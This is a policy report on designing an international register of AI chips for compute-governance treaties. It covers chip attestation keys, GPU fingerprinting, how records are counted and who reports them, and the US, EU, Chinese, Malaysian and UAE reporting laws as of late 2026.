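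The key supports confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data as it travels between the main processor and the GPU, and keeps it in protected memory while the GPU works on it. Attestation usually happens once, at start-up. In Nvidia's own benchmark of a language model on its B300 chips, confidential mode reduced output by 1% to 7.5%. Operators might object to a permanent loss, so requesting an occasional signature for the register would be better than requiring the mode at all times.

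Repairs can cause false alarms. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by setting fuses that permanently switch off a faulty memory channel. The GPU then works normally, but its physical measurements no longer match the reference values, and attestation fails with certain driver versions. Nvidia says this failure is not a security flaw. A register should therefore record separately whether the chip signed with the right key and whether its hardware and software are in the expected state. A repaired chip may pass the first check but fail the second, and an inspector who saw only "failed" might suspect a fake.

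The more serious risk is that the owner extracts the key. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks among the threats that Nvidia's design does not address. That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents GPUs and worries that its cloud provider might look at its data, but a treaty register has to work even when the chips belong to a state that has good laboratories and can take years. Once such a state has the key, it can use another device to sign in the chip's place, and signature checks will not detect the substitution.

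Because each chip has its own key, a cheater would have to extract 2,000 keys to replace 2,000 chips with decoys, unless they found a flaw that all the chips shared. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that hardware for treaty checks does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, and compares this standard to the IAEA's. This standard is more realistic, but it still requires the random inspections that Baker and colleagues describe.

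Cheating is also possible without extracting a key. Whoever controls the certificate authority can issue certificates for devices that are not real chips, so each party to a treaty would have to trust the other's manufacturers or observe how they issue keys. A computer at a declared site could also forward the inspector's random number to a chip elsewhere and return that chip's signature. A valid signature proves that the chip's key is in use, but inspectors need a separate test to locate the chip.

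### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

Two chips of the same model are never physically identical. Tiny differences in wires and transistors make some parts of each chip slightly faster than others, and software can measure this pattern. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used the speeds of a graphics chip's individual execution units to tell apart computers with identical hardware and software. This kind of fingerprint uses no secret key that a cheater could extract. Researchers have since tried the idea on data-centre GPUs.

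*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) measured how long each of the L40's 142 processor groups takes to fetch data from the chip's shared cache. The time ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on the processor group and on which part of the cache held the data. Two L40s had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their patterns of fetch times differed enough for a classifier to tell the cards apart every time. An hour at full load did not change either pattern. The test shows that two cards of the same model can differ measurably, but a sample of two provides little evidence of how often cards in a large population would look alike.

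*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found similar stability on two Blackwell GPUs under heavy load. But the two GPUs were different products with different numbers of processor groups, so, as the paper notes, the result does not show that the method can distinguish two cards of the same model.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) reports the test most relevant to a register, run on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud service. The test program makes the GPU's processor groups race to increase a shared counter. Each group records the values it reads, which show the order in which the groups reached the counter. This order varies from chip to chip. A number called a seed determines which threads take part and how long they wait before each round, so different seeds give different fingerprints on the same chip.

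The program ran 10 times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Eight runs per GPU and seed served as the registered fingerprints, and the other two served as tests. The program compared each test with all registered fingerprints for that seed and picked the closest.

| Test | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
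| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

An error rate of 1.2% is large for an inspectorate, because at a site with 10,000 chips it would produce about 120 wrong results even if every chip were genuine. If errors were independent, a second run would reduce that number to one or two. But a chip whose fingerprint has drifted with age would fail every time, and Tee and Happel have not tested how fingerprints hold up over months, after transport or at different temperatures. Even the perfect score for two runs is statistically compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 150 wrong results at the same site.

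The test was also easier than an inspector's task because every GPU in it was already registered, so the program only had to choose the best match among 24 candidates. An inspector must also be able to reject unregistered chips, which requires a limit on how different two fingerprints from the same chip may be. Tee and Happel found that repeated runs on one GPU were usually similar but occasionally differed a lot. A strict limit would therefore reject some registered chips, and a loose one would accept some unregistered ones. Among millions of chips, more will also have similar fingerprints, and the researchers expect to need more fingerprints per chip.

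Each check has to use a new seed, because the owner could store the answer to an old one. Checking a chip daily for five years would take 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, the factory would spend almost 12 hours registering each chip before selling it. Weekly checks would take 260 seeds and reduce this to about 1 hour 40 minutes. The program uses all the chip's processor groups, so each check would probably also interrupt other work for a few seconds.

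The method's resistance to cheating is unknown. Tee and Happel point out that it fails if an adversary can simulate a chip well enough to compute the right answer in time, and that ruling this out would take repeated attempts to break the method. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that a new one might catch a cheater who has defeated the known ones. For now, a fingerprint is best used as a second check on chips that also have a key. For an older chip without a key, it could be the only check beyond an identifying number, but the register would have to take the first fingerprint on the owner's premises and trust that the owner had presented the right chip.

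### Support from other chip makers

Nvidia's public documentation covers every type of identifier in the table except the fingerprint, which needs no support from the maker. AMD's Linux driver reports a unique ID for recent GPUs that stays the same when the GPU moves to another machine. Huawei's npu-smi tool reports the serial number of an Ascend board, and its programming interface can return an identifier for the die. Google runs most of its TPUs in its own data centres, where a security chip called Titan gives each server an identity rooted in hardware, but Google publishes little about identifiers for individual TPUs.

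It is less clear for these three companies than for Nvidia whether an outside body could check a secret key in each AI chip. AMD and Google helped to start the Caliptra project, so their future chips may well offer this. Until then, a worldwide register would have to accept identifiers of different quality, and it should record which kind it has for each chip. Otherwise, an identification based only on a copied serial number would look as reliable as one based on a signature made with the chip's own key.

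### Die, module, server or rack

An entry in the register can refer to a die, a module, a server or a rack. A die is a single piece of silicon. Manufacturers mount one or more dies on a module, together with memory. Several modules go into a server, and servers go into a rack.

The die is the hardest unit to swap, but counting dies causes confusion because Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C each combine two dies that customers buy as one chip. One state might report 10,000 chips and another 20,000 dies for identical data halls. Servers and racks are easy for inspectors to count, but technicians regularly change their contents.

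Suppose server S has eight H100 modules, numbered 1 to 8, and the register lists it as one entry with eight chips. Module 3 breaks, and a technician replaces it with module 9. The server still has eight chips, so the entry looks right. The supplier then repairs module 3 and sells it to another company, which installs it in its own server. If that server isn't registered, module 3 is now missing from the register, even though no entry has changed. If the entry for server S listed the module numbers, someone would still have to update it after the replacement. Otherwise, it would include module 3 and omit module 9.

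These errors affect a larger share of servers and racks than of individual modules. If technicians replace 3% of modules in a year, at random and without updating the register, 3% of the module entries will be wrong. But a server with eight modules has a 22% chance of at least one change (1 − 0.97⁸), and a rack with 72 has an 89% chance. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, about 270 of the 1,250 server lists would contain an error. Once repaired, the 300 removed modules could fill 17 clusters just above the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s.

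Some manufacturers also give larger units their own identities. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* page lists certificates for switch trays, the parts of a rack that connect its GPUs. According to Nvidia, each tray's private key is in a separate security chip, and an authority for each manufacturing facility certifies the key. A valid tray key helps to confirm which rack an inspector is examining, but it provides no evidence about the GPUs next to the tray.

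The most practical unit to register is the chip as the customer buys it, identified by a key or number in its silicon. The register can record the module, server and rack as details that may change. On some systems, Nvidia's nvidia-smi tool already reports the chassis serial number and the slot and tray that hold each GPU. An operator could send these details with the chip's own number, so that a swap like the one in server S would appear in the next report.

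## What each record contains and which company reports it

An inspector can use an identifier to tell one chip from another. To check compliance, the inspector also needs to know where the chip is, which other chips it is connected to, and which companies own it, house it, run it and use it. These may be four different companies, so the rules must specify which of them has to report.

### The fields of a record

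The register clause in the MIRI draft (Scher et al.) covers only hardware. It would require each state to list the location, type, quantity and interconnects (the network links between chips) of all AI chips in its registered clusters, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". It doesn't require company names, so an inspector who found 500 chips missing wouldn't know whom to question. The list also wouldn't show who had trained a model at the site.

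A workable record also includes dates, the source of the evidence and who fills each of four roles. The owner has legal title to the chips. The host provides the building, power and cooling. The operator runs the machines and decides who can log in. The tenant is the customer whose software runs on the chips. A large technology company may fill all four roles at its own sites.

| Field | Why inspectors need it | Who already has it | Cost of supplying it |
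|---|---|---|---|
| Location, down to the hall | To visit the site and compare it with satellite images | Host, operator | Very low |
| Chip model | To convert chips into H100-equivalents | Operator, owner | Very low |
| Quantity | To calculate total capacity | Operator | Low |
| Chip identifiers | To notice chips that someone has moved or counted twice | Maker, operator | Low through software, high by eye |
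| Interconnects | To decide which chips form one cluster | Operator | Moderate, because networks change |
| Owner | To follow sales and enforce penalties | Owner, lender | Low, unless several investors share title |
| Host | To get into the building | Host | Very low |
| Operator | To have someone who can answer questions | Operator | Very low |
| Tenant | To learn who controls the computation | Operator, from its bills | Low for large customers, high for every rental |
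| Dates | To tell a change from a contradiction | Every company involved | Low |
| Evidence for each field | To know how far to trust it | Register staff | Moderate |

Most of this information is already in some company's files. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on chips that can enforce rules themselves, predicts that a registry of data-centre chips would cost little to manage. That is plausible for most fields, but recording identifiers and tenants can cost far more.

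An operator with suitable software can export the identifiers of 10,000 chips as a file. If a technician has to read the stickers instead, and needs 20 minutes to open, read and close each eight-chip server, the 1,250 servers would take about 417 hours. The words "where available" in the draft would let an operator skip that work and leave the field empty. Under a stricter rule, an operator could leave the field empty only if it gave a reason and supplied the server's serial number.

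How much work it takes to fill in the tenant field depends on which rentals must be reported. Suppose a cloud company rents out 100,000 chips, and the average customer takes 24 of them for two days. Reporting every rental would produce about 760,000 entries a year. If the company reported only rentals of at least 1,000 chips for at least 30 days, it would file at most about 1,200 a year.

Each record needs the date of delivery, the date the chips started work and the date the count applies to. Without these dates, a difference in timing can look like an error. A maker may record 10,000 chips as delivered in March while the operator reports none until June, and both may be right. Epoch AI notes that chip vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The finished servers still have to reach the buyer, and installation can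 take further weeks or months.

Each field also needs a note of its evidence, because the quality of evidence varies within a record. For example, an inspector may have counted the chips in person, while the tenant's name comes only from the operator. Satellite and aerial images can show a site's buildings and cooling equipment but, as Epoch AI acknowledges, may not show who owns or uses the chips. The form should offer "unknown" as a separate answer from "none" so that staff don't guess.

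Epoch AI's public database of large AI data centres is organised similarly, with three kinds of linked record: the site with its owner and users, a timeline of dated milestones, and dated counts of the chips there. A register divided the same way could add a new tenant without changing the chip list. Its entries would not match Epoch AI's one for one, because a single Epoch AI site may contain several physical clusters. Epoch AI groups buildings that share a hardware owner or facility operator and are usually less than 10 km apart, even if no network connects them.

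### Why one cluster can have many companies behind it

OpenAI would hardly appear in a register that listed only owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, the highest of the five developers covered. But OpenAI owned very little of that hardware and rented most of it from cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

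CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer type of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's active data-centre capacity at 850 MW, enough for about 700,000 H100s at the power use that Scher and Thiergart assume. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers. When a developer rents this capacity from Microsoft, the company that bills it does not run the machines. The register should list the company that runs the machines as the operator, the reseller as a tenant, and the reseller's customer beneath the reseller.

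A data centre can also have several owners. Epoch AI reports that other investors or the data-centre developer own part of some of xAI's data centres, and it expects the same of Meta's planned Hyperion site. Such investors often use a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold one asset or project. Few inspectors would connect that company's name alone with Meta or xAI, so the owner field needs to list both the legal owner and whoever ultimately controls it.

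Chips can also serve as collateral for a loan. The lender doesn't control what they compute, but it may be able to seize and sell them if the borrower stops paying. The record should list the lender as having a claim on the chips, not as a second owner.

These roles can change without anyone moving a chip. xAI once owned most of the computing capacity it used. SpaceX then bought xAI and by September 2026 was renting out part of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. An inspector who relied on the original records would look for the wrong owner and miss two of the tenants.

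Company names can also be too broad. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can use only some of Google's chips, because Google rents out others or needs them for its own products. Epoch AI cannot see how Google divides them, so its 90% range for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. For chips that a company uses itself, the tenant field should name the division.

A project's name can also wrongly suggest that a state owns it. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which non-US governments support to further national interests. According to Epoch AI, companies appear to own most of these projects. If a register listed the state as the owner, the people maintaining it would send questions to a ministry that may have no access to the machines.

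### Counting the same 10,000 chips once

Suppose a leasing company borrows from a bank to buy 10,000 H100s for one rented hall. A property company owns the building. A cloud company leases the chips, runs them and sells most of the capacity through a reseller to an AI developer.

The leasing company reports the 10,000 chips it bought. The cloud company reports the 9,840 it runs, because 160 are away for repair. The developer reports the 9,600 it rents. Each figure is true, but they add up to 29,440, nearly three times the actual number of chips. If companies had to report only chips they both own and run, the total would instead be zero, because the leasing company runs none of these chips and the cloud company and the developer own none.

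To avoid counting a chip twice or missing it, the register counts each chip once, in the cluster where it is installed, using the cluster operator's report. Other companies' reports about the same chip are attached to that entry but don't add to the total. If no operator reports a chip, the register counts it once from its owner's report, in which the owner must explain where the chip is.

| Who reports | Chips reported | Already counted | Added to the total |
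|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company (operator) | 9,840 | 0 | 9,840 |
| Leasing company (owner) | 10,000 | 9,840 | 160, under repair |
| Developer (tenant) | 9,600 | 9,600 | 0 |
| Total | 29,440 | 19,440 | 10,000 |

The rule works only if the companies use the same identifiers. If the leasing company copied serial numbers from its invoices and the cloud company exported UUIDs from its software, the register would find no matches between the two lists and count 19,840 chips before including the developer's report. Operators should submit both numbers for each chip so that the register can match either list.

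When chips have no usable identifier, the register can take the operator's count at each address and use the other companies' totals only as a check. This method is weaker than matching identifiers, because an owner with chips in three cities can compare only totals. If two companies claim to operate the same hall, staff must resolve the conflict before adding either count.

Tenants raise a different problem because they can rent the same chips at different times. If one customer rents the 9,600 chips for 18 days and another rents them for the next 12, both can truthfully report 9,600 chips for that month, and adding their reports would count each chip twice. Tenants should therefore report chip-hours. The two customers would report about 4.1 million and 2.8 million, which add up to the 6.9 million that 9,600 chips can supply in 30 days.

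The same mistake is possible with public data. Epoch AI publishes one set of estimates by owner and another by user. Its median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and those chips are already in the owners' totals, so adding the two sets together would count them twice.

### What cloud providers know about their customers

A complete list of chips shows what hardware is available for a digital cluster, but not who has combined the chips into one. The tenant decides what the chips compute, and needs only an account and a password to use them. To identify tenants, the register depends on what cloud companies know about their customers.

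*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which drew on interviews with six cloud companies and a review of privacy policies, reports that the companies already collect customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and the IP addresses they log in from. Customers can fake much of this information. For billing, the companies also record which hardware each customer used and for how many hours, and customers can hardly alter those records. Providers therefore have much stronger evidence of how much computing a customer used than of who the customer was.

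Providers usually design their services so that they cannot see a customer's code or data. They can still make an informed guess about the type of work from power use and traffic between servers. In one experiment that the paper describes, a program classified AI workloads by model type with 95% accuracy. But the data came from more than 3,000 jobs on a research system. Those jobs are probably more uniform than commercial ones, and nobody was trying to disguise them. According to the paper, even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

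A customer can also avoid attention by splitting its work. Suppose a developer uses three subsidiaries to rent 4,000 H100s from each of three clouds for 120 days. At the FP8 rate used earlier, each provider would calculate a maximum of 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below a cap of 10²⁶. Together, the three groups could perform 1.23 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would exceed the cap even if splitting the work wasted 15% of their computing power. The register could list all 12,000 chips with correct serial numbers and addresses, and still no single provider's records would show a violation.

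Identity checks, which banks call know-your-customer (KYC) checks, help connect the three accounts. For higher-risk clients, they look for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the client. If all three clouds had to identify beneficial owners and report them in the same format, the register could show the combined total of the rentals. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that thorough checks are feasible because so few customers rent enough chips to train the largest models.

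The checks are much less useful if a state is behind the deception. Scher and Thiergart see KYC rules as a step towards a log of how chips are used, but think they are unlikely to apply to international verification. A state could order its cloud companies to accept a false name, or supply the false documents itself. The tenant field is therefore good evidence when a government supervises companies, but weak evidence when one government checks another.

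A log of each customer's work would fill some of the gap. The simplest version that Scher and Thiergart describe records whether each job is training or inference, which model and project it belongs to, and how large it is. They think an operator could probably fake such a log, because nobody re-runs the work to check it.

Tenants' names are also commercially sensitive, which will affect how much of this field states will share. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that auditors receive anonymous usage reports. One method sends cryptographic challenges to random chips and shows only whether each chip is busy. That could reveal unreported activity, but it would leave the tenant field blank. As a compromise, the operator could keep the names on file and release them when rentals linked to one beneficial owner pass a set size. Rentals could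 be linked across clouds if every operator reported the same code for the same beneficial owner.

### Which company should report

The MIRI draft makes states responsible for the register they submit. Within each state, Scher and colleagues would require every person or organisation "with" a cluster above the threshold to declare it. In the example of the 10,000 chips, that could be the leasing company, the property company, the cloud company or the developer, so the law needs to name one of them.

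| Who reports | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Few companies, and a record of every chip sold | Where chips go after the first sale |
| Owners | Legal title and something to lose | May never see the machines |
| Hosts | Cannot move the building | May not know what is in a customer's racks |
| Operators | Can read identifiers, networks and bills | Idle chips have no operator |

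Reporting by chip makers is the easiest to enforce. Convergence Analysis, a research group, estimated in 2024 that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US government would have to deal with only two or three companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also starts with chip makers, factories and suppliers, which would report their production and sales to an international body.

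Chip makers soon lose track of their chips. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and other distributors, and buyers rarely disclose what they have bought. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Epoch AI found no confirmation from Meta that it carried out the plan, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer. The law could require makers to track every later sale, but Convergence Analysis points out that US law had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a transfer between them. Google and Amazon have also used their own chips mainly in their own data centres, so there is usually no sale to report.

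*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of these chips and must keep records under export controls, which is the argument for having owners report. Reporting by owners works well for a technology company that runs its own data centres, since it is both owner and operator. It works less well for a special purpose vehicle with no technical staff, which would have to ask the cloud company for nearly every field and could not check the answers.

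A host knows who rents each hall and how much electricity it uses, so it can easily report that a customer draws 12 MW. But it usually has no right to open the customer's servers, so it can't tell whether they contain 10,000 H100s or a smaller number of faster chips.

The operator should have the main duty to report. It is the only one of the four that can supply nearly every field from its own systems, and it can read the identifiers without stopping the machines. The duty must cover companies that use their chips themselves as well as those that rent them out. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests including large technology companies' internal use in know-your-customer schemes, and *Governing Through the Cloud* would not exempt a company for calling its use "internal".

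A company running a forbidden training project will probably be the operator, and so would be reporting on itself. The other companies should therefore still file short reports. Makers would list each chip and its first buyer, owners would list the chips they hold and who runs them, and hosts would name every customer that uses more than a set amount of power. An operator that wanted to hide 2,000 chips would need the owner to leave them out too, and would still have to explain the maker's record of selling them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly recommends comparing registry entries with factory output, customs papers and cloud companies' purchases.

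These extra reports are much less effective when one company is owner, host and operator, as at many of the largest sites. The maker's sales record may then be the only outside evidence, and a company that designs its own chips may control that record too. For those chips, the register would need production figures from the factory that made them. TSMC, for example, could report how many AI chips it made for each designer.

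The law should also specify who reports when the operator does not. If a chip has no operator, its owner should report it. If the owner is abroad and does not respond, the host should report the chips in its building, since the host is within the state's jurisdiction and can withhold power until someone files a report. For chips in storage, the warehouse company can take the host's place. How a state can impose these duties depends on its national law.

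## Getting legal power to collect the records in each country

No country is known to require every operator to file the full record described above, but several have laws that collect part of it for other purposes, such as saving energy or stopping smuggling. Laws that make companies file a record save the people compiling a register more work than laws that only make companies keep one and show it on request, because a central list can grow without officials having to know which company to ask. Fewer laws let officials enter the building.

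### The United States

The US plan of 2023 probably came closest to a general register of clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government question companies about industries that matter for defence. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a detailed rule. It would have required quarterly reports from companies that had a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second or planned to acquire one within six months. The maximum penalty for refusing was a year in prison or a fine of $10,000, which is less than one H100 chip usually costs. BIS never completed the rule, which lost its basis when President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind it in January 2025.

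US law now reaches further into foreign data centres than into American ones, because it works through export controls. Until November 2026 these controls applied only to shipments, so Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes this gap.

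Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold equals about 757 H100s. At the FP8 rate used earlier, that many chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two weeks and 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over four years.

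Suppliers must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls those customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier must be able to produce this information, and if the data centre refuses to provide it, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Operators therefore have a strong reason to collect the names needed for the tenant field. But the names mostly stay in company files, so BIS has to ask for them.

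The rule also requires licences for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports to BIS every month. For a shipment on 10 March, the report would be due on the first business day of April. These reports are the closest part of the rule to a register, but they record deliveries, so they would not show that a chip had moved a year later.

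A change of customer can also require a licence. This applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already provided this much computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, so some details may still change.

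Older US rules required more in return for easier trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a licence for each shipment, but required applicants to accept on-site reviews by US officials. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, added conditions for large companies approved to operate in many countries. These companies would have had to give the Bureau 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building a data centre in a new one.

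The AI Diffusion Rule also exempted small orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s, counting shipments from all exporters together. To enforce this limit, officials would have needed a running total for every recipient, which is a simple register of deliveries. The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally abolished it along with the 2024 data-centre programme. This also removed the advance notice of chip movements, which would have helped a register more than most of the current duties do.

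US export records don't cover chips that stay in the United States. The 2023 plan for reporting domestic clusters has lapsed, and no general federal requirement has replaced it. A register built from export records would therefore be weakest in the country where many of the largest clusters are.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to protect advanced AI chips abroad with a "chip security mechanism", a way to check whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Chip makers would have to pass on credible information about diversion, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports.

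The committee's version of the bill would not require location tracking or remote shutdown, although the bill is known as a chip-tracking law. The Commerce Department could also accept existing business practices or waive some requirements. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a clause that allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one kind of mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows the date of an audit can move chips beforehand. The objection is sound, but the department could still choose unannounced dates under the word "periodic". The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

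By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Congress still had to vote on the package.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's later decision is better evidence that tracking is feasible. Eastland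 reports that the company will require neoclouds outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are for US government audits. If Nvidia enforces this condition, some records could exist before any law requires them.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal exports 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. It isn't among the three chip measures Eastland lists for the defence bill. BIS would have 120 days to open a secure reporting channel and would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days. The bill could bring in evidence about chips whose owners would never report them, though it wouldn't require anyone to register anything.

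A third bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House. It would let the Commerce Department require a license for remote access to chips if the use posed a serious security risk, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The November rule still depends on an export or transfer of hardware, so authority over rentals would give the department a firmer basis for demanding tenants' names.

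### The European Union

The EU has a compulsory database of data centres, but its purpose is to measure energy use. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, operators must report each data centre whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kW. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every May. Operators give the site's name, municipality, owner and operator, its energy and water use, and general measures of server and storage capacity, but not chip models, chip identifiers or tenants. Only totals for each country and for the EU are public.

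At Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 1.2 kW per H100, 500 kW can power roughly 400 chips, so the threshold is low enough to cover nearly every cluster that matters for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. It also covers many buildings with no AI chips, and the reports don't show which buildings those are.

The European Commission's first assessment, in 2025, put the response at only a little over a third of the data centres that should have reported. The scheme was new, some operators probably did not know it applied to them, and each member state sets its own penalties, so those that did not report were not necessarily hiding anything. But low compliance makes concealment easier, because a hidden AI cluster would look like any other data centre that had failed to report. If 2,000 data centres should report and only a third do, officials have more than 1,300 missing reports to follow up, which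 would take about 2,700 inspector-days at two days each.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but not of the clusters used to train them. The EU's energy database would be a good basis for a register if the EU added questions on the type of AI chip, the number of chips and the largest tenants. It already contains the addresses, which usually take the most work to find.

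### China

China's official schemes are meant to help customers find spare computing capacity in other provinces, partly because some new data centres have stood half empty. The China Computing Platform, run by a research academy under the industry ministry, gathers information from provincial platforms and had connected about ten of them by August 2025.

In May 2025 the ministry published a plan for linking this capacity. It calls for common standards, identifiers and rules by 2026, and a nationwide connection of public computing capacity by 2028. The identifiers are for computing resources that a customer can look up and rent. They would help a register match an offer of capacity to a site. They could not replace chip identifiers, because one identifier might cover a whole pool of servers, and the operator could replace half the chips without changing the identifier.

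The plan covers public capacity, meaning capacity offered to outside customers. A company that keeps a cluster for its own models has less reason to appear on the platform, and the plan sets no fine for staying off it. The Chinese government can get information from companies in many other ways, so it may well know much more than the platform shows, but a foreign inspector could not rely on that.

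National totals are also hard to compare across countries. China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity in mid-2025 at 788 EFLOP/s, or 7.88 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That equals about 796,000 H100s if the figure counts 16-bit operations, but at least 1.59 million if it counts 32-bit operations, which an H100 performs at most half as fast.

### Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates

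Since July 2025, anyone who exports high-performance US AI chips from Malaysia, or ships them through the country, has needed a permit and has had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The permit creates no record of chips that stay in Malaysian data centres, but that may change. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

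Together, the two measures would let the authorities check whether any chips are unaccounted for. Suppose operators report importing 150,000 H100s and the government has issued permits for 20,000 to leave. Then 130,000 should still be in the country. If the data centres draw only 120 MW for AI, that is enough to run about 100,000, and the authorities would have to ask about the other 30,000. Those might be awaiting installation, or they might have left without a permit.

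The United States took the opposite approach with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), applying fewer checks to a trusted buyer. In July 2026 it placed the UAE in A:5, a group of close partners in its export rules. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) calls the UAE the first Arab state with that status. According to *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026), the change opened the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips without a licence.

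Some licence requirements remain. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes one for the UAE, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) links this requirement to the July rule and adds that BIS will normally approve applications.

Each exemption deprives a register of some data. In August 2026 an applicant for a US licence still had to state the total TPP of each item, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. A preapproved buyer files no application, so BIS doesn't receive that figure unless another rule requires it. The US government avoided this problem in the five other countries by requiring monthly reports for American companies that need no licence. The same requirement would suit the UAE.

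### Where the schemes fail to fit together

| Scheme | Who reports | Threshold | Content | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster plan of 2023–24 | Companies with clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Clusters and large training runs | $10,000 or a year in prison | Lapsed |
| US remote-access rule | Exporters and later holders of the chips | 12 million TPP for customers from listed countries | Licence applications, customer checks | Export penalties, up to 20 years in prison | In force |
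| Chip Security Act | Exporters and chip makers | Advanced AI chips sent abroad | Location or inventory, signs of diversion | Depends on the final text | In the defence bill, not yet law |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Any informant | None | Evidence of illegal exports | Existing export fines | Passed by the Senate |
| EU energy database | Data-centre operators | 500 kW | Site, energy, general capacity | Set by each member state | In force |
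| China Computing Platform | Provincial platforms | Public capacity | Capacity available to customers | None in the plan | Incomplete |
| Malaysian permit | Exporters and shippers | Any high-performance US AI chip leaving | Notice of the shipment | Criminal penalties | In force |
| US licences for the UAE | Suppliers to buyers without preapproval | Any covered chip | Licence application | Export penalties | In force |

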